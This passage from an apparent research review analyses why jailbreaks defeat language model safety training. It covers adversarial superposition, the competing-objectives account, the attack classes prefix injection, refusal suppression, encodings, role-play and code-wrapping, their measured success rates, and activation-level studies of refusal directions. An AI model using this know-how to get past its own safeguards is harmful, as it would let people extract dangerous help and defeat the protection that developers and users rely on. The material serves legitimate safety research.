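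The attacks found by projected gradient descent were close to these predictions. The cosine similarity between actual and predicted attacks was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random directions scored 0. Methods that do not use gradients matched the predictions less closely. In the largest network, with a smaller limit on the attack, the similarity was 0.97 for gradient descent but 0.55 for a method based on how trial changes affect the network's scores. Someone writing jailbreaks by hand has even less information than that method uses.

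Shi and colleagues point out that the formula for the best attack would hold even without superposition, so results that match it do not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Varying the compression gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In a separate test with the width fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%, so a wider layer helped at high compression but did not remove the vulnerability.

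Attacks transferred more often when the training data constrained the directions more strongly. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% did. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The absolute orientation of the directions doesn't matter, because rotating them all together changes neither their overlaps nor the best attack.

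Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer just before the final class scores and attacking the networks with small changes to the pixels. For each successful attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the target and original classes' directions. They excluded the target and original classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with the narrowest layer and fell steadily as the layer widened.

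| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between overlaps and attack | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy without attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

With 100 classes, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.34. The researchers also found the pattern without a narrow layer. They strengthened weight decay, the penalty on large weights, until the activations occupied about 6 effective dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

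The last row of the table shows that widening the layer removed most of the overlap between class directions but barely improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that reduced capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since ordinary accuracy rose as the layer widened. It also means that overlap in the final layer cannot be the main reason the widest network failed. Overlap in earlier layers or fragile patterns in the images might be responsible, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and the researchers expect that to be interference mainly where capacity is tight.

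### Overlapping features in language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for exploitable interference in language models. They began with two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and used sparse autoencoders to estimate the directions of their features. They then identified pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. When they pushed a model's activations along the direction of one feature in a pair, the model's next-word predictions shifted towards words associated with the other. The shift was larger for pairs with more overlap, even after they controlled for similarity in meaning.

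A jailbreak has to work through text, so their experiment with prompts is more relevant. The researchers placed short passages that strongly activate one feature in front of a prompt and checked whether words related to the other feature became more likely. They also tested larger models with passages based on overlaps shared by the two small models. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, science words entered the 30 most likely next words in 48.2% of trials after passages chosen for high overlap and 42.2% after random ones. With Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the rates were nearly identical, at 20.4% and 20.2%. In Pythia-70M, one of the models that supplied the overlaps, the chosen passages did worse than random ones, at 23.1% against 28.6%. Results for places and numbers were similarly uneven, and several other types of target showed no clear transfer.

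Text that activates one concept can sometimes nudge a model towards an unrelated one, but the effect is small and unreliable. The main experiments measured next-word predictions, not refusals, and a shift of a few percentage points is far from enough to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker who optimised the text for this purpose might have a larger effect.

The researchers also did not count how often the overlapping concepts appeared together in training, so it is unclear whether they rarely did. Some pairs may have been related in ways that are hard to see. Language models asked to look for a less obvious connection found a plausible one in 27.7% of the overlapping pairs. In a separate test, a model compared two pairs that were equally similar in surface meaning, only one of which overlapped strongly, and chose the strongly overlapping pair as more closely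 related 64.3% of the time. Gong and colleagues suggest that "Beethoven" might overlap with frustration because texts often mention the composer's deafness. An overlap like that would come from concepts that do occur together, which is the opposite of what the interference account requires.

### From pixels to sentences

Some of the argument about images applies directly to language models, because they also compress heavily. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 activations to predict which of more than 128,000 possible tokens comes next. But it is unclear whether overlap governs successful attacks on large models. Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that their findings remain relevant at that scale.

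The idea of a non-robust feature also applies to jailbreaks, because Ilyas and colleagues' definition works for any specified set of permitted changes. For a jailbreak, one could permit any rewording that leaves the request as harmful as before. A cue would then be useful if it helped the model tell requests it should refuse from requests it should answer, and non-robust if an attacker could remove it by rewording. Suppose most harmful requests in the safety data contained certain English words that harmless requests seldom did. A model could learn to refuse based on those words, and an attacker could remove them with a translation or a cipher without changing the request. The use of English itself would not be a useful cue if the harmless requests were also in English.

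With jailbreaks, it is harder to tell whether the right answer has stayed the same. Stevinson and colleagues could compute the right answer in their simple task, and anyone can see that the altered truck is still a truck. But fiction can change what someone is asking for. A model that writes a convincing scene about a crime without giving usable instructions may have done nothing wrong, yet its reply would count as a jailbreak under a loose rule for judging success.

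The size limit in image attacks does not carry over to jailbreaks. Image attacks are puzzling because such small changes suffice, and the calculation of the best attack assumes a fixed limit on the size of the change. A role-play prompt may add hundreds of words and change the activations a great deal, so its author does not need the most efficient direction. The puzzle there is why a large, meaningful change removes the refusal, and many things change at once that could explain it. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search are a closer match to image attacks, since the search can use gradients. But these strings also consist of whole tokens, which an attacker cannot adjust by fractions the way one can adjust a pixel.

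An attack on a classifier also has less to preserve than a jailbreak does. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car can disturb the scores for horses and ships and still succeed, provided that "car" scores highest. A jailbreak has to leave the model able to understand the request and write a useful answer. In the image experiments, attacks disturbed the other classes most where overlap was greatest. If interference also causes jailbreaks, the jailbreaks that depend on it most should damage the answers more often. Researchers could test this by comparing answer quality across attacks that succeed equally often.

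### What each explanation predicts for jailbreaks

| | Bug in one network | Useful but fragile cue | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why refusal fails | The model fitted its safety data in an accidental way | The attack removes a cue on which the model relied to recognise requests it should refuse | Added concepts overlap with the refusal direction and lower its reading |
| Where the attack should transfer | Hardly anywhere, even to a second model trained on the same data | To models that learned the same cue | To models with similar overlaps between features |
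| What should help | Less overfitting, or cleaner safety data | Harmful examples without the cue | Less overlap with the refusal direction, or a threshold that tolerates it |

The middle column is close to the coverage account. A cue stays useful throughout safety training only if few harmful requests in the data lack it, and adding requests that lack it would widen coverage. Both this explanation and the missing-support one fit ciphers and translation better than role-play that keeps the telltale words. To explain that kind of role-play, the model would have to be relying on a different cue, such as the request not being framed as fiction.

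Transfer alone is weak evidence for interference. An attack that transfers widely is unlikely to depend on a bug in one network, but it could depend on a shared cue or shared overlaps, or it could work because several developers left out the same kind of example. Training on similar data also does not guarantee similar directions. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, it classified CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, and its class directions were arranged in a different order in each run. The researchers think the shared arrangement in their other networks came from classes that were hard for all of those networks to distinguish.

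Small language models broke on more similar jailbreaks when they shared a pretrained network, but this does not settle the question. The models may have kept similar directions from that network, and pretraining could also influence which cues a model learns from its safety data. Engstrom and colleagues make the equivalent point about images, that a useful pattern may exist in the data without every network learning it.

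A version of the mislabelled-image experiment could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would alter harmless requests until a safety-trained model refused them, then train a second model to refuse the altered requests while still answering ordinary harmless ones. If the second model then refused ordinary harmful requests, the alterations must have done more than exploit bugs in the first model. To distinguish useful cues from interference, the second model should be built from a pretrained network whose features overlap differently from the first model's. Useful cues should still teach it to refuse harmful requests, but alterations that worked only through the first model's overlaps should not.

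## How do jailbreak taxonomies explain the failures?

Researchers have proposed many taxonomies of jailbreaks, and some give a cause for each class. The most influential, from Wei and colleagues in 2023, attributes jailbreaks to only two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Developers have long since replaced the models it was proposed for, but recent work such as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks this way.

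### Competing objectives

An attacker can write a prompt that makes a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues think this works in two steps. The model first follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and training penalized refusals of harmless instructions. The model then goes on to answer because a refusal would be very unlikely to follow such an opening in pretraining text. In refusal suppression, the prompt forbids the usual wording of a refusal. This makes the start of an answer more likely, and pretraining then favors continuing it.

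To test whether the content of these instructions mattered, the researchers changed it and kept the rest of the prompt the same. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests with prefix injection, but only 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. It answered 8 with refusal suppression, but none when the rules encouraged the wording of a refusal. The numbers are small, but the differences are in the direction the explanation predicts.

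The other cause, mismatched generalization, is the gap between what pretraining covered and what safety training covered. Wei and colleagues give encodings as an example, along with prompts that bury the request among unrelated instructions or demand an unusual output format.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labeled the replies by hand. The 32 requests they used came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers could already have trained their models to refuse them.

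| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Standard text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Those three combined | 56% | 66% |
| Those three plus constraints on style, content and format | 94% | 81% |
| Best role-play prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

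The researchers then tested the strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3, so the attacks were not tailored to the first 32 requests.

The success of the combinations gives little support to the combination account, which concerns ingredients that the model handles well alone. Most of these ingredients already worked alone on some requests. If an attacker had tried the first three separately, and each had succeeded or failed independently of the others, at least one would have worked on about 61% of requests with GPT-4 and 48% with Claude v1.3. The actual combination did slightly worse than that on GPT-4 and better on Claude, so only the Claude result hints that the ingredients reinforced each other. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the training data, so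 they could not check whether the ingredients rarely appeared together there.

The role-play results fit the coverage account better. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The four role-play prompts from the sharing site succeeded on at most 9% of requests with that model, while other kinds of attack still worked. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it came in one of these role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the framing instead of recognizing the harm.

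### Why scale alone might not help

Wei and colleagues argue that neither failure will disappear just because models get bigger. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do. A common safety training method penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior, so its tendency to answer remains. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a bigger model understands more kinds of input and safety training has to cover them all.

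Wei and colleagues support the second point by comparing two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not decode the requests. GPT-4's greater capability let it decode them, and it complied with 34%. The best role-play prompt was less effective on the newer model, with its success rate falling from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a harmful request cannot flag it.

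### How much of this still describes current models?

The individual success rates are out of date. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eleven attacks on eight open-weight models. Unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that put the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encoding attacks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

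These rates are rough because the automated judge, when checked against human labels, flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If it had flagged safe replies that often throughout the benchmark, the overall rate would have been higher than 18.7%. Its error rate must therefore vary with the kind of reply, so some of the differences between attack classes may come from the judge's errors.

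The benchmark also complicates the argument about scale. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters. The average change for the five larger models was roughly zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. This does not refute Wei and colleagues' claim, which was about scale alone, because the larger models probably also had better safety training. Some may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with role-play.

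Competing objectives remain a practical problem for some models. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), prefix injection succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on undefended models and 3% to 4% of the time with a defense that uses the refusal direction. In a related attack, the attacker writes the opening of the reply instead of asking the model to write it. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports that this attack succeeded up to 99% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it almost completely. So training a model to be both helpful and safe does not always leave it with this weakness.

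*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports one part of the worry about scale. It finds that jailbreaking reduces a model's abilities less when the model is more capable, so a successful attack on a stronger model gives the attacker more useful answers.

### A proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable?

Wei and colleagues argue from experiments, while Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue mathematically in *Mission Impossible* that safety training leaves room for jailbreaks. They split a prompt into a concept c, which is the subject of the request, and a query q, which is how the request is presented. In their model, the attacker can change q but not c, which matches most jailbreaks.

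The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible. The query changes only how likely each one is.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove them, and the model still gives mostly meaningful answers.
- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities over answers by a distance of up to ε toward the harmful ones.

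A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. Su and colleagues want p to be very small, since an attacker can ask repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. They prove that an attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, and a increases with the number of harmful ones. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The factor γ measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the region where a shift of ε cannot make them harmful. The probability is over the models that safety training might produce, not over repeated attempts on one model.

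As an invented example, suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 11 of them harmful, with p = 1% and ε = 0.05. Su and colleagues' approximation gives a = 0, and Φ(1.58) is about 0.943. If γ is 1, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 94%. If γ is 10, this lower bound falls to 43%. If γ is above about 18, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

The theorem is therefore weaker than its name, "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It shows that jailbreaks are likely unless safety training reliably puts models in the very safe region. Su and colleagues argue that this is hard because pretraining text contains many more harmful answers than people can counter with safe ones. Their argument is plausible, but it is separate from the theorem. A theory of jailbreaks would also ideally explain why rewording can shift the probabilities by ε, but the theorem assumes that it can.

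The proof does not require the query to be rare or its pairing with the concept to be unusual. Even a plain request counts as a jailbreak if it gets a harmful answer often enough. The theorem therefore does not support the combination account, although splitting prompts into queries and concepts resembles it.

Su and colleagues also changed the training method, which tests the idea of competing objectives more directly. Training penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behavior, and like Wei and colleagues, they blame this penalty for pulling the model back toward harmful answers on harmful requests. For those requests only, they measured the drift from the model's earlier behavior on a safer version of the prompt. Averaged over eleven kinds of test, including plain requests, attack success fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Applying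 the safer wording to every prompt made safety worse. The penalty seems to be part of the problem, but most of the attacks that worked before still worked.

### Sorting attacks found in the wild

Other researchers start with prompts that people have used. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites over a year. They measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another and linked prompts that were similar enough. An algorithm then found 131 groups of linked prompts. The researchers read the 11 largest groups and gave them names such as "Virtualization" and "Narrative".

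This groups prompts by wording, which helps track a prompt as users copy and edit it but can separate prompts that use the same trick in different words. Wording can still matter to a defense. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, most of the collected prompts rarely worked. But Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 47.7% to 85.7% by changing 10% of their words, so whatever safeguard OpenAI had added apparently depended heavily on the exact text.

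*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) classifies jailbreaks by tactic rather than exact wording. The researchers took about 16,850 harmful prompts from logs of ordinary chatbot use and identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of them. GPT-4 then labeled the tactics in every prompt and defined any new ones. Grouping similar definitions reduced about 105,000 instances to 5,688 tactics, such as hiding harm in humor or adding a disclaimer. These classes describe what a prompt does, so they apply even when it is reworded, but they still don't describe what goes wrong in the model.

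The way the researchers selected prompts makes it harder to infer which tactics caused the harmful replies. They kept only prompts that got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model, so there are no failed attempts for comparison. A tactic could be common because it works or because users like it. The average prompt also contained more than six tactics, any of which might have been unnecessary.

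### What the classes imply for the three accounts

Mismatched generalization is nearly the same explanation as the coverage account. An attack of this kind supports the combination account only if someone shows that pairing the concepts has an effect beyond that of each concept alone. It supports the interference account only if the concepts' directions also overlap in a way that weakens refusal.

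A jailbreak can exploit competing objectives without using an unusual input. People often tell a chatbot how to begin a reply or which words to avoid, and a model could comply with a harmful version of such a request because training gave refusal too little weight. Under the coverage account, the model may instead comply because safety training rarely showed it refusing after an agreeable opening. If so, adding such examples should fix the problem with little loss of other abilities, whereas if the goals conflict, the fix should make the model somewhat worse at following instructions or predicting text.

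Role-play is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues put the popular role-play prompts under competing objectives because these prompts contain detailed instructions and often dictate how the reply should begin. But the persona might also be missing from the safety data, or rarely appear with the harmful topic in pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that most of their jailbreak prompts resembled ordinary prompts about games and characters, so the role-play was not unusual, but they did not measure how often it appeared with each harmful topic.

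Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, add a third cause of failure, lack of robustness, which applies to harmful inputs that safety training covered too thinly. This looks like a milder form of the same coverage problem. They also need a "mixed" class for attacks that exploit more than one weakness, and they acknowledge that researchers don't have a good understanding of why safeguards fail.

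### Why a class is not a cause

Researchers usually classify an attack by reading the prompt, and the same prompt can fit several explanations. Wei and colleagues classify burying a request among unrelated instructions as mismatched generalization. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same technique as "cognitive overload", on the theory that it diverts the model's attention from its safety constraints. Researchers cannot tell which label is right from the attack's success alone.

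A theory can lead to successful attacks even if it is false. Wei and colleagues designed new jailbreaks from the two causes they proposed, and many of them worked, but someone who believed in cognitive overload would also have tried distracting instructions. Changing one part of a prompt, as they did with the neutral greeting, is better evidence because it shows which part matters, but not why. An agreeable opening might make refusal an unlikely continuation, or it might activate features that interfere with the refusal direction. Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

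The recent benchmark has the same limitation. Violent crime had one of the lowest rates of unsafe replies without attacks (1.6%) and the largest increase with them (to 16.7%). Maple and colleagues attribute the increase to the models no longer recognizing a request once an attack has changed its form. But a model that recognized the harm and complied anyway could have given the same replies. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the model's activations.

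## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

Activation along the harmfulness direction tracks whether a model represents a request as harmful. If a jailbreak lowers that activation, interference from the added concepts is a natural explanation. If the activation stays high, interference could only act later, by weakening the refusal direction, and competing objectives would explain the jailbreak at least as well.

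A low harmfulness reading would not prove the interference account, because poor coverage in safety training could also cause one.

### How researchers find and test a direction

The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

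They then scale v to length 1. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used 300 requests of each kind.

If activations are sums of feature directions, then v is also a weighted sum of them, and each feature's weight is the difference in its average strength between the two sets. Suppose a harm feature always has strength 1 in the harmful set and 0 in the harmless one, while a chemistry feature averages 0.4 and 0.1. Then v includes the harm direction with weight 1 and the chemistry direction with weight 0.3. Matching the two sets by topic removes most of the chemistry direction, but it doesn't separate harm from refusal, because models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

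To test whether a direction affects behavior, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h, or remove whatever lies along it:

h_new = h − (h · v)v

If adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, v influences refusal. But v could still represent harm rather than refusal, since a model that classifies a request as harmful will usually refuse it. Large changes can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to v. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) subtracted a random vector in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, and between 29% and 43% of previously successful jailbreaks failed, sometimes only because the answer was garbled.

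Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as wording.

### From one direction to two

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these methods to a range of open chat models. In each one they found a single direction that made the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added. They computed it at the fixed markers that follow the user's message and open the assistant's turn. They called it the refusal direction because of its effect, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

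To distinguish recognizing harm from refusing, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected plain harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker before the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. So the model seems to represent harmfulness where the request ends and refusal just before the reply begins. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

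Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". This fits a direction that promotes the words models use to refuse better than one that represents harm. In the comments on their forum post, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, without representing a decision to decline.

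In their experiments, some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading while the harmfulness reading stayed high. Harmfulness directions also varied more across types of harm than refusal directions did. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average, and it may give a low reading for a kind of harm that was rare in the sample.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that a subspace of several dimensions controls refusal better than one direction. Chua and colleagues cite evidence that refusal has separate components for role-play and hypothetical framing. Measuring only one direction could miss changes in the others.

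### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

Ball and colleagues tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models, using 352 harmful requests. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each request into a harmless one that kept most of the wording. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction at the end of the prompt, compared with the same kind of request without a jailbreak. The reduction was much smaller in MPT 7B.

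Lower perceived harm doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work, because the attacks that lowered it most didn't succeed most often. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona reduced perceived harm less on Qwen 14B and succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks probably succeed in more than one way, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

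In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from five models and seven attacks. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones and found that jailbreaks moved a model's activations toward the safe side. Jailbreaks also strengthened the parts of the network that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal. These changes correlated strongly with the shift in the probes' output.

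An older result seems to contradict both. Zou and colleagues (2023) found, according to Kumar and Ahuja, that a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The 2023 study covered only two types of jailbreak, so differences in the attacks could explain the disagreement.

Where the measurement was taken could also explain it. Ball and colleagues took their main reading at the marker that ends the user's message, in the region where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. Their "harmfulness" reading may therefore have partly measured refusal, which has to fall if a jailbreak works. Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt. The results were similar, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. The same problem may also affect the probes in *JailbreakLens*. When He and colleagues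 converted the probes' direction into vocabulary, they got one set of words that express agreement and another that express refusal. A probe that had learned only about harm would not obviously produce these words.

### Three attacks with three different patterns

Chua and colleagues measured the two directions at the separate positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified. They compared successful prompts from three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. One attack gives the model a persona, another has a second language model keep rewriting the request until it works, and the third hides the request in a programming task. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B.

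| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction | Both directions during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Repeated rewriting | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Weak |

The persona attack is the clearest case of a model representing the harm without refusing. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) report this pattern in three model families in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. In the programming attack, the model seems to miss the harm, because its activations resemble those for a harmless request.

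The rewriting attack is the strangest case because the model complies even though the refusal direction is active. This is evidence against the version of the interference account in which added concepts work by lowering the refusal reading. It also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' claim, in one of their summaries, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the answer starts. The readings in the table come from layer 27, where the two directions are nearly at right angles. At layer 12 they are closely aligned, so the difference would be less clear at an earlier layer. Activity as late as layer 27 also may not be what determines whether the model refuses.

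The last column uses directions that Chua and colleagues computed from the first 32 tokens of the answer. With the persona and rewriting attacks, the harmfulness and refusal directions both become strongly active once the model is writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes what it is producing, but too late to change its response. But by then the model is processing its own harmful text as well as the request, so a strong reading during the answer does not show that it understood the request from the start. Each attack's reading also comes from the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

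If a model represents harm but fails to act on it, strengthening the link should help. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activated both directions together, during the prompt and during the answer. Their main comparison does not include the persona attack, for which this should help most, but it includes four others. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Linked directions |
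|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive framing | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Programming task | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

Linking the directions worked well except against the programming attack, which fits the idea that this attack leaves little harm signal to link. But ordinary refusal training on the same data did about as well against the rewriting attack, so these results are weak evidence that a missing link was the original problem. The linked model had a clearer advantage on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusing 3.5% of them, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, linked training did reduce the programming attack's success rate, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

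### What a harmfulness reading responds to

The three patterns depend on the harmfulness reading being reliable for prompts that look nothing like the plain requests used to find it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 38 ways of reading harm from activations.

The first test was whether each reading followed the model's own decision. It compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. If a reading reflects a model's decision, it should be higher on the requests that model refused. The test combined the two models' results into a score that is 0 when both give the same reading and rises when each model's reading follows its own behavior. The probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal scored 0.45. The harm reading proposed by Zhao and colleagues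 scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, which supports the claim that the two positions carry different information.

Mishra and colleagues then tested the readings on 2,248 requests whose wording had been changed without changing how harmful they were. Some used slang or a persuasive justification, some had a jailbreak-style wrapping, and some were harmless requests with one or two alarming words. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request got a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. The reading at the end of the request scored 62%, while a simple classifier based only on the words and word pairs in the text scored 75%. When harmful and harmless requests had the same kind of jailbreak wrapping, the published version of the reading separated them little better than chance.

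These results suggest that harmful wording might explain the patterns in *HARC*. A persona prompt usually leaves the harmful request in plain words, while rewriting changes the words and a programming task breaks them up or disguises them. A reading that mostly responded to harmful wording would therefore be high for persona prompts and low for rewriting and programming tasks, whatever the model had understood. Chua and colleagues found their harmfulness direction from plain requests, using the same kind of calculation that Mishra and colleagues tested, so their readings could have this weakness. If so, a low reading may mean that the method missed the harm, and a high one may mean only that the model detected some dangerous words.

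The activations contain information beyond word counts. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class reached 81%, about the same as a classifier trained on a separate model's summary of each sentence. On requests with a persuasive justification, the probe outperformed that classifier by 11 percentage points. So a model can hold information about harm that a simple difference of means does not recover. This is another reason not to conclude from a low reading that the model missed the harm.

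The results also conflict with the original evidence for using this reading as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues reported that the reading was 75% accurate on persuasive jailbreaks with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 did better than the reading on reworded requests with all 15 models.

Their check of the replies matters for every study that compares successful and failed attacks. They had counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. When they audited 135 replies to harmful requests that had passed this test, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in different words. When refusals are mislabeled as answers, a model's refusal signal would seem to be active while it complied.

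### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Ball and colleagues offer the best evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each type, they averaged the change in activations between the plain request and the jailbroken version. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed successful jailbreaks of various types. Whichever vector they subtracted, even one computed from near-gibberish suffixes, at most 14% of the attacks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made models comply.

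Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a large overlap. If two vectors shared one component and were otherwise at right angles, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the shared component made up half of each vector's squared length. But every vector comes from comparing a prompt that the model tends to refuse with one that it tends to answer, so some of the overlap may just reflect the loss of refusal. Different attacks could cause that loss in different ways, and restoring refusal would still stop all of them.

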